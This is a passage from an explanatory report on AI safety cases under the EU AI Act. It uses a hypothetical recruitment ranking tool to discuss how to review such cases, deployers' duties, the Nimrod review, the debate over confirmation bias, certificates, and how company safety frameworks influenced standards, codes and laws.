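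#### 2. Test the scope against the actual use

The best way to check the scope is to watch recruiters at work, because they may not use the tool as the manual describes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing an AI agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and the same list works for simpler tools.

Their examples include recruitment agents that schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. Suppose the logistics firm connects the ranking tool to its email system so that everyone outside the top twenty gets an automatic rejection. The recruiter no longer makes every final decision, so the provider's safety case does not cover this use, however good the test results are.

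#### 3. Look for missing hazards

The reviewer should list possible harms before reading the provider's risk analysis, since a ready-made list makes it harder to think of others. Talking to a recruiter and a disability organisation would help. For the ranking tool, the reviewer might notice that the online form does not work with a screen reader, so some blind applicants never reach the tool and are not counted in its error rate. A job description might also require a driving licence for a job that involves no driving.

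The reviewer then compares the two lists. The provider should either address each extra hazard or explain why it falls outside the case.

#### 4. Challenge each inference with defeaters

For each step of the argument, the reviewer assumes the evidence is accurate and asks how the claim could still be false. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes a *rebuttal*, which is evidence that the claim is false, from an *undercutting* challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

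The provider claims that recruiters overrule the ranking when it is clearly wrong. Logs showing that another customer's recruiters accepted every shortlist, mistakes included, would rebut this. Even without such logs, the provider's trial provides no evidence that recruiters catch wrongful rejections, which are the more harmful mistake. Recruiters in the trial saw only shortlists, so they could remove unsuitable applicants but could not add suitable ones who had been left out. The provider could fix this by repeating the trial and also showing recruiters some of the rejected applications.

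The reviewer should record each defeater with the provider's answer and avoid combining the results into a single confidence score. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any method of calculating such scores is trustworthy in practice. Proponents usually supported their methods with one example that gave a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

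#### 5. Check the dates and independence of the evidence

Each test should cover the version in use and come after the latest change to the language model. The reviewer also needs to know who chose the data, who ran the test and who could have suppressed an unfavourable result, a question that also arises with outside reviews of frontier models.

A reviewer with little time can check a random sample of the raw records. If 5% of the records are wrong, 59 records are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

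1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

The reviewer should also run the tool, since testing can reveal faults that don't appear in the documents, as it did in the emotion recognition trial by Autischer and colleagues.

#### 6. Check that substitute references are named honestly

The phrase "compliant with prEN 18228" suggests a legal status that a draft does not have. In an honest entry, the provider would say that it used the enquiry draft of May 2026 to identify hazards, that the draft has no legal effect and that it set the 2% limit itself. If an entry uses a vague phrase such as "aligned with upcoming EU standards", the reviewer should ask which draft the provider used, which clauses and for what purpose. One misleading reference is a reason to check the rest of the case more closely.

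The review should end in a decision to accept the case, accept it on conditions or reject it. Each condition needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. An unanswered defeater that could mean serious discrimination should block the use it affects, even if the rest of the case is strong.

### What the employer must add for its own applicants

Suppose the logistics firm's warehouse is near a border, and 40% of its applicants have worked mainly abroad. In the provider's test sample, the figure was 5%. The tool wrongly rejects 0.2% of qualified applicants with local work histories but 6% of those with foreign ones, because it does not recognise many foreign employers and qualifications. These figures are invented, but they show how an accurate test report can mislead a customer:

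- Provider's sample: 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6% ≈ 0.5%
- Logistics firm: 0.60 × 0.2% + 0.40 × 6% ≈ 2.5%

The tool is well within the 2% limit on the provider's sample but exceeds it at the logistics firm, even though the software is the same.

The firm should first ask the provider to break down its results by type of work history. In a test of 1,544 cases, about 77 would involve foreign work histories. The provider should expect about eight errors overall, five of them in those 77 cases. With that result, it could pass its own test while already having evidence of the problem.

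If the breakdown is unavailable, the firm needs a local test. By the earlier calculation, the test would need 149 qualified applicants with foreign histories, and no errors, to support the 2% limit. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 applications a year, about 400 of them from people with foreign histories, and a quarter of those people are qualified. That is about 100 qualified applicants a year, so the firm would need about 18 months to collect enough cases. It could collect them sooner by using applications from earlier years, if data protection law allows it, or by combining its cases with those of similar employers.

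In the meantime, recruiters could read every application that the tool leaves out. There are 900 of these a year, so at three minutes each this would take 45 hours. Reading only those with foreign histories would take about 18 hours, but the firm would be sorting people by something closely related to national origin and should take legal advice first. Reading all 900 would protect applicants now, though it would use up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

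The firm also has to show that its own recruiters can do this job. The provider's twelve recruiters may have had a quiet room and plenty of time, while the firm may have one recruiter handling 200 applications on a Friday afternoon. The firm would get better evidence from a short trial under its normal working conditions, with some qualified applicants planted among the rejections, than from the provider's result.

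The firm's addition to the case can be brief. It should describe the applicants, explain how they differ from the provider's sample, give the local results and name the person who can switch the tool off.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Much of this local evidence also helps the firm to meet its legal duties. Article 26 applies to deployers of Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, unless the grace period for older systems covers them. Based on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the logistics firm would need to keep these records:

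| Duty | Useful record |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | A note of the settings and permitted jobs |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Recruiters' training records and written permission to overrule the tool |
| Make sure that input data under the firm's control are relevant and representative | The comparison of its applicants with the provider's sample |
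| Monitor the tool and report problems | Monthly figures by group and a list of contacts |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months | A storage and deletion plan |
| Tell applicants that it uses the tool | The text of the notice |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives before workplace use | A dated letter |

The duty to inform workers is easy to miss in recruitment, because most applicants do not yet work for the firm. But some already do, such as a warehouse employee who applies for an office job, and the tool would affect them directly.

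If the firm has reason to think using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The firm should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, since a recruiter in the middle of a busy hiring round is badly placed to decide.

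Six months of logs may not be enough for a bias test. At the rate assumed above, they would cover about 50 qualified applicants with foreign histories, a third of the number the firm needs. The firm could keep the necessary records longer, but it would need a data protection reason and a deletion date.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It probably does not cover the logistics firm, but it would cover a city council that used the same ranking tool.

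The council would have to describe:

- how it will use the tool, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those groups
- how people will oversee the tool
- what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer would then send the results to the market surveillance authority. If it has already done a data protection impact assessment, the amended Act lets it refer to the relevant parts instead of repeating them. In similar cases it can also rely on an earlier assessment, including the provider's. It should be cautious about relying on the provider's assessment if its applicants differ from the provider's sample.

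In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire to serve as the template for this assessment. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment and when. Deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, and the Commission plans an online version. The council can draft its answers now, because the template follows the structure of Article 27.

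Before the Commission drafted the template, ENNHRI (2025), the network of European human rights institutions, recommended that assessors should have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, and that the main purpose of assessments should be to prevent violations. An organisation that wants a detailed model before the official one is ready could look at DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and rights assessments, though at 64 pages it is long for a small employer.

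The questionnaire's structure does not settle how to rate a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers, though the Commission published it with a warning that it is not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method as rating likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores or an average across rights. For the ranking tool, an average could hide a high risk of discrimination behind a low risk to privacy. Test results can still help justify choosing one level over another.

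Article 27's list does not require the council to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The council could answer every question accurately and still deploy a tool that treats people unfairly, so it still needs to review the safety case. It can use the assessment as evidence about its own setting.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

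- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the logistics firm sold the ranking tool to its subcontractors under its own brand, it would be in the first situation, though a contract could divide the work differently. Choosing a setting that the provider has tested should be safe. Retraining the tool on the firm's own past hiring decisions would probably be a substantial modification, because the provider did not plan for it and it could introduce the biases in those decisions.

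Using the unchanged tool to choose people for promotion is harder to classify. The tool is already high-risk, so the rule on newly high-risk systems does not apply. It is debatable whether a new use alone is a "change to an AI system". Either way, the firm would be ignoring the instructions, and the safety case would no longer apply.

More employers may unknowingly take on a provider's duties by using general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a recruiter regularly pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. The developer did not sell the chatbot as a recruitment tool, so the employer may have changed the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then need its own technical documentation, conformity assessment and safety case.

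The original provider normally has to give a new provider documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But it does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. An employer that ignores this restriction in a chatbot's terms of use could have all of a provider's duties but very little of the information needed to meet them.

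### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. It caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. According to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for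 30 years, and the work became a "tickbox" exercise.

Haddon-Cave's review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. It recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to move attention away from the assumption that a system is safe. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the safety case regime's faults, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment.

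An AI provider could repeat the "safe anyway" mistake by arguing that its ranking tool is fair because forty employers have used it without complaint. Rejected applicants rarely know why an employer turned them down, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence. The Nimrod safety case was flawed despite having an independent adviser, so a reviewer should look for signs that an adviser changed something, such as a corrected hazard or a postponed release.

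### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. An engineer assigned to argue that a system is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the argument seems complete. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (dated 2016 in a library catalogue), Leveson notes that regulators differ greatly in the evidence they require.

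Hawkins identifies two related problems: companies write the safety case after they have finished the design, too late to influence it, and they treat the case as paperwork. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

In *Safety Cases*, proponents Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that companies write a case only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hawkins blames poor practice rather than the method. He proposes that authors challenge each level of the argument before they build the next, and that independent reviewers examine the case several times during development.

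Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. On a safety engineering mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* why assessors in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from it. Another message in that discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its author saw no systematic bias.

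These observations from experienced engineers make it less likely that safety cases are uniquely prone to bias. But they are not measurements, and people are poor at noticing bias in their own field. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Hawkins's remedy fits this evidence best, because it does not depend on the author being unbiased. The ranking tool's provider could pay an outsider to spend two days looking only for applicants whom the tool treats unfairly. If nobody has recorded a serious objection to a safety case, it probably has not been reviewed thoroughly.

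### Certificates presented as proof of conformity

A buyer may receive a certificate instead of an argument, and a salesperson may wrongly present an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of conformity with the AI Act. The documents a buyer is most likely to see have quite different meanings:

| Document | What it means | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outsider examined the company's management of AI | Which offices and activities it covers |
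| EU declaration of conformity | The provider states that the system meets the Act and takes responsibility for this | The version, date and signature |
| CE marking | The provider indicates that the system conforms to the Act and other relevant EU laws | Whether it has a declaration behind it |
| Notified body's certificate | A designated body has assessed the system | The system, the expiry date and any restrictions |
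| "AI Act ready" badge | Whatever its issuer decided | The criteria and who paid for it |

For most Annex III systems, including the ranking tool, the CE marking is based on the provider's own assessment. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. If a salesperson says a notified body has approved the ranking tool under the AI Act, the buyer should ask for an explanation.

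A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system also expires after at most four years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier, so the buyer should confirm its status with that body. The logistics firm cannot tell from a certificate, even a valid one, how the tool treats applicants who have worked abroad.

### What empirical studies have measured

Researchers have mostly measured what people think of safety cases, not whether systems with them cause less harm. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, call the evidence for its value poor and regard accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main investigation they discuss, by Rinehart and others in 2017, drew only on earlier literature and interviews. Rinehart and others extracted seven claims about the benefits, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods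 alone and organise information better.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They generally found assurance cases helpful for communicating about safety, but complained of poor tools, weak links with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced staff. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and people who have spent years writing safety cases may be inclined to value them.

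Recent work on AI has similar limits. The emotion recognition trial had no comparison team that spent the same time on ordinary testing. In the study of a wildfire monitoring system, researchers used AI to build assurance cases and judged the quality themselves. No study seems to have compared the harm done by similar AI systems with and without safety cases.

Such a study would have to be very large. If 2% of comparable systems cause a serious incident and safety cases cut this to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Habli and colleagues also mention a lack of public examples, shared data and funding. They point out that most other safety activities have never been tested this way either, so the fair question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

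An experiment on reviewing would be much easier. Researchers could plant one serious flaw in a safety case and ask half of the reviewers to follow a set procedure, while the rest read it as they normally would. About 100 reviewers in each group would probably be enough to detect an increase from 40% to 60% in the share who found the flaw. The experiment would test whether steps like the six above help reviewers find mistakes, but it would not show that applicants are better off.

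The lack of evidence affects how a small company should spend its time. Habli and colleagues warn that money for a safety case is likely to come from another safety activity. If the ranking tool's provider has ten days left before release and has not tested the tool on CVs with foreign work histories, it should run that test before refining the argument.

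## Whether early safety cases shape the final rules

A company that writes a safety case before the standards exist may hope that its methods will end up in them. It would then have less to change later, and its competitors might have more. Some supporters of early safety cases argue more broadly that good early practice gives regulators something to copy. Similar wording in a company's document and a later rule is often the only evidence for this, and it is weak.

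### Four findings that people often confuse

The claim that an early safety case "shaped" a rule can mean four different things:

| Finding | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The rule uses the same terms as the earlier case | The two texts |
| Shared requirements | The rule demands something the earlier case already did | The two texts, read closely |
| Traceable contribution | Somebody carried an idea from the case into the rule | A comment, citation, set of minutes or similar record |
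| Counterfactual difference | Without the case, the rule would have been different | A comparison, such as successive drafts or a similar rule made without the case |

Suppose the European standard on bias requires providers to report results for combinations of groups, such as women with disabilities. The provider of the ranking tool already does this, so the standard and its safety case would share a requirement. But equality organisations on the committee may have wanted the same thing without having heard of the provider. If the committee's records show that it added the clause in response to the provider's comment, the provider's contribution can be traced, though the committee might have added the clause without that comment.

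A calculation with invented figures shows how little a match can prove. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the committee would include the clause without the provider's comment, and a 20% chance that the comment would persuade it otherwise. The clause then appears with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If it does appear, the chance that the comment made the difference is:

0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%

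If the clause is so unusual that the committee had only a 5% chance of thinking of it, the same calculation gives 0.19 / 0.24, or about 79%. Odd details are therefore much better evidence of influence than sensible ideas that many people could have had.

Safety cases can also influence the final rules without leaving any matching text. If voluntary safety cases persuade legislators to drop a planned rule, they have had a large effect, but there is no clause to compare them with.

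### How a safety case can reach the people who write the rules

#### National standards committees

The most direct way to influence a European standard is to help draft it. Experts apply through their national standards body to join JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. The European Commission also points to StandICT.eu, a programme that has given more than 900 European experts over €7 million for work on digital standards. The average of roughly €7,800 each could help the ranking tool's provider pay for travel, but it would not cover the time of an engineer who spends months in meetings.

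An expert can introduce a test method from a safety case while the structure of the draft standard is still open. This takes time, so companies that can pay someone to attend meetings regularly have an advantage unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

#### Comments during public enquiry

Commenting on a finished draft takes far fewer resources. According to ETUC, anyone in a member country with a stake in the subject can comment during the public enquiry, even if they do not belong to the national standards body.

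A useful comment identifies the clause, explains the problem and proposes replacement text. The ranking tool's provider could comment that a test on ordinary CVs would miss a high error rate on scanned CVs, attach its results and suggest a clause requiring a separate test for them. It helps if other people can repeat the test. The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards covers whether tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices.

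However, comments come after the committee has settled most of the structure. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they also defer the comments to the next edition. The provider would then influence an edition that may appear years after the provider needed a standard.

#### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the supervising authority sees a company's evidence first-hand. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea of sandboxes to a British adviser who modelled them on clinical trials. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016. Supporters value sandboxes partly because regulators learn from them where rules are unclear or out of date.

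That learning can reach other companies through guidance. Spain's AI guides, which came out of a sandbox, are one of the clearer examples. But individual companies' contributions are hard to identify in the guides, and a national guide is very different from a European standard.

Ahern also writes that companies may avoid sandboxes because they worry about confidentiality, because the authority cannot relax the law for them, and because they leave without a presumption of conformity. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies that get in. If each country's sandbox gives different advice, companies could choose the most lenient one. The lessons that inform the rules would then come from an unrepresentative group.

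#### Consultations on codes and laws

Codes of practice are more open to outside input. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the AI Office ran a consultation, which closed on 18 September 2024, before drafting of the EU code for general-purpose models began. Anyone could submit evidence. But a consultation may attract hundreds of responses, and submitting evidence does not show that the drafters used it.

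After a standard is finished, member states and the European Parliament can still formally object to a cited standard that fails to satisfy the law. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A company cannot start this procedure itself, but it could use test results to show its government that a system can follow the standard and still discriminate.

### Who takes part in the EU committee

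Outsiders struggle to trace contributions to the AI Act's standards because they cannot easily find out who wrote them. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on committee members' interests. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

The best available figures come from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This suggests that industry does not outnumber everyone else, but the independents could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also does not show who drafts the text or has time to attend every meeting.

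Several organisations that represent wider interests have important roles:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ETUC | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups |
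| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Appears mainly to monitor the work |

5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part. The four organisations in the table together receive about €4.2 million a year in EU funding, but this covers standards on every subject, not just AI.

An organisation can take part in drafting a standard throughout without outsiders being able to identify what it contributed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and arguing for clear requirements that protect consumers, but does not name a clause that ANEC proposed or changed.

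The Commission also influences the drafts. Seven of its officials observe the committee. They cannot vote and do not draft, but they explain the law and point out problems that could prevent citation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and consistency with one another. Committee members have a strong reason to listen because the Commission decides whether to cite the finished standards.

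### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of this process, arguing that large technology companies had too much influence. It wanted the Commission to make minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations public, have consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

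The legal argument rests on the unusual status of harmonised standards, which private organisations write but the EU's Court of Justice treats as part of EU law. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho added in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the AI standards would involve broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

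The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public's right to see cited standards does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because those rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge.

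That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does little to justify keeping their names secret, since a rule could require experts to disclose their employers without excluding anyone. In April the Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, especially access to agendas, minutes and membership lists (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Court had not decided whether the public interest could require disclosure of those documents too.

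The decision in case 1974/2025/MIK came on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

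The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether the committee is balanced. The decision also came six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286, too late to open up the drafting of that standard. It could still affect the drafts on bias and data quality, where a record of who proposed each test and limit would be particularly useful.

### Automated driving

The history is longer for self-driving vehicles, whose developers published safety case frameworks while governments were still deciding how to regulate the technology. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published its framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the claims below it cover normal driving, faults, foreseeable misuse, continuous improvement and the company's trustworthiness. Much of this structure came from Uber's self-driving unit, which had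 published a similar framework before Aurora bought the unit.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The approach aims for "absence of unreasonable risk" and combines evidence about the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour and the company's operations.

Both documents appeared after the first edition of UL 4600, the American standard on safety cases for autonomous products, came out in April 2020, so they cannot have influenced that edition. UL revised the standard in 2022 and 2023, and the companies could have contributed to those later versions. Developers also had seats on the committee and may have shared unpublished work. But the standard's influence on the companies is clearer, since both frameworks refer to it.

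#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that a company seeking authorisation for a self-driving vehicle should submit a safety case. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed their review, requires the government to issue safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail on authorisation to regulations, and the government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

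The Law Commissions would probably have recommended safety cases even if no American company, including Aurora and Uber, had published a framework. British regulators had used safety cases since the 1960s, and the government had already asked companies to prepare one in its 2019 code for trials of automated vehicles.

Their review is still a good place to trace contributions, because they published three consultation papers and analyses of the responses. A researcher could compare a company's response with the recommendations made before and after it. This would be much harder with the EU's AI committee.

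#### The UN regulation on automated driving

The closest match is the United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving systems, which requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, supported by tests and on-road monitoring. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. A regulation approved in June would normally take effect the following January, so this one did not yet bind manufacturers in early December 2026.

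The draft uses the same language of unreasonable risk as Waymo. Both probably took it from ISO 26262, a standard for electronic systems in cars that defined safety in those terms in 2011. ISO 26262 also required a safety case, so that shared requirement may have come from there too. To show that Waymo influenced the draft, a researcher would need to find a more distinctive feature of Waymo's approach in the UN draft and trace it through the working party's documents, many of which are public.

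The companies' published frameworks therefore get these grades:

| Rule | Shared vocabulary | Shared requirements | Traceable contribution | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, first edition | Yes | Yes | No, because it came first | No |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Limited | In the Law Commissions' advice, but not spelled out in the Act | Not established | Not established |
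| UN draft regulation | Yes | Yes | Not established | Not established |

This history suggests that it helps to have a tested method available, but it gives little evidence that a company changes the law by publishing its own safety case.

### From company frameworks to codes and laws

The record for frontier AI is shorter but has better evidence of influence. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model would need. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to other companies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

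A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments now expected many more companies to adopt a practice that had been limited to three, though compliance was still voluntary.

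The EU code of July 2025 links safeguards to capability levels, which is a distinctive feature of the companies' policies. A drafter who started from ordinary product safety law would be less likely to choose this approach. Several of the companies also took part in the drafting, and model providers had their own workshops with the people leading it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised this as privileged access.

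There is therefore strong circumstantial evidence that the company frameworks contributed to the code. Evidence that they influenced a particular measure would have to come from the successive drafts and the comments on them. The code would fairly likely have looked different without the frameworks, because the AI Act only requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and does not specify this way of doing it.

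California's SB 53 is the clearest record of developers' early practices shaping the final rules. In the law's opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made it an industry best practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. It then required large developers to publish them. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, partly because it would turn existing practices into a common requirement.

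It is harder to tell whether the frameworks made the law stronger or weaker. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill described in ETUC's September 2024 newsletter, would have required developers to follow and disclose a safety plan for models costing more than $100 million to train. It also included yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 kept the published framework but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

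The voluntary frameworks may have helped part of the failed bill, SB 1047, survive in SB 53, because legislators could present the new bill as a modest extension of what companies already did. The frameworks may instead have given legislators a convenient, weaker alternative. The veto and the lobbying around it could also explain the change on their own. The idea of a compulsory safety plan, however, did not depend on the Seoul commitments, since SB 1047 was introduced three months before them.

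New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's law.

| Rule | Shared vocabulary | Shared requirements | Traceable contribution | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes | Very likely, since companies with frameworks signed them | Likely |
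| EU code | Yes | Yes | Likely, from distinctive features and company involvement | Fairly likely for the form |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the legislature's findings | Likely for the form, unclear for its strictness |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through California | Unclear |

In all four cases, governments adopted the companies' format more clearly than they adopted any particular limit. An early safety case can therefore greatly influence the paperwork regulators demand without settling what a model must achieve.

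### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the EU standard

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, seemed well placed to become a harmonised standard. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and companies soon began to obtain certificates. JTC 21 preferred to base its work on international standards where it could, and had a project to adopt this one as a European standard, listed in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. In January 2024 the law firm DLA Piper (2024) expected it to be harmonised.

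That forecast lasted a few months. In May 2024 the AI Office indicated that the standard did not fully match the AI Act, according to Smith, who edited the European standard that replaced it. By the end of August, the committee's internal dashboard, as copied in ETUC's newsletter, included the note "Will not be harmonised by the EC". The dashboard also already listed a new project on quality management for regulatory purposes, the future EN 18286.

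#### The gaps in the international standards

Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) had looked for gaps earlier. Their *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. They expected dedicated European standards to fill many of the remaining gaps.

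After the Act became final, JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explained more fully why international work was not enough. Its main points would affect the ranking tool as follows:

| Gap | What the Act needs | Consequence for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Existing standards tend to protect the aims of organisations that use AI | Protection for people's health, safety and rights | A cheap legal settlement may limit the employer's loss, but the applicant has still suffered discrimination |
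| They often look at the organisation | Attention to each system throughout its life | A well-run company can still sell a biased version of the tool |
| Some contain only guidance | Requirements that someone can verify | A provider cannot gain a presumption by following a recommendation to "consider" bias |
| Many do not address newer systems, such as generative AI | Requirements suited to current technology | The tool's language model may create risks that the text does not mention |

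The first two gaps explain most of the decision on ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act define risk and in the purpose of their management systems. Adding a few clauses would not have resolved these differences, because the meaning of risk affects planning, testing and the decision about what is acceptable.

The gap on guidance applies more to ISO/IEC 23894, which gives advice on managing AI risks. JTC 21 adopted it as a European standard but still began a separate one to support Article 9.

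The JRC is part of the Commission, which decides on citation, so its analysis is not an independent check on that decision. Its reasons are still persuasive because readers can compare the aims of the two texts themselves.

#### What survived from the international standards

ISO/IEC 42001 was not chosen for legal status, but some of its content may have been kept. JTC 21's dashboard described the new project as building on several international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The JRC also thought that some of ISO/IEC 42001's technical and organisational clauses could be reused. The draft of EN 18286 contains notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to the annex comparing the two standards.

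The vocabulary and some of the requirements overlap, and the dashboard records a connection, which is more evidence than there is for most of the driving examples. But the identical wording on recording faults is weaker evidence than it looks. ISO uses the same basic structure and much of the same text in all its management system standards, including ISO 9001 on general quality management, and the draft of EN 18286 also has an annex on ISO 9001. The European drafters could therefore have found the same wording without ISO/IEC 42001.

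The influence of international work on the other European standards varies by subject. The committee adopted ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, almost unchanged. Its editor at ISO came from IBM, and the editor of another adopted standard, on machine learning systems, came from Microsoft. Company staff can therefore hold central positions in work that later becomes the common vocabulary. But an editor has to reflect an agreement among many experts, so these roles do not show that either company dictated the terms.

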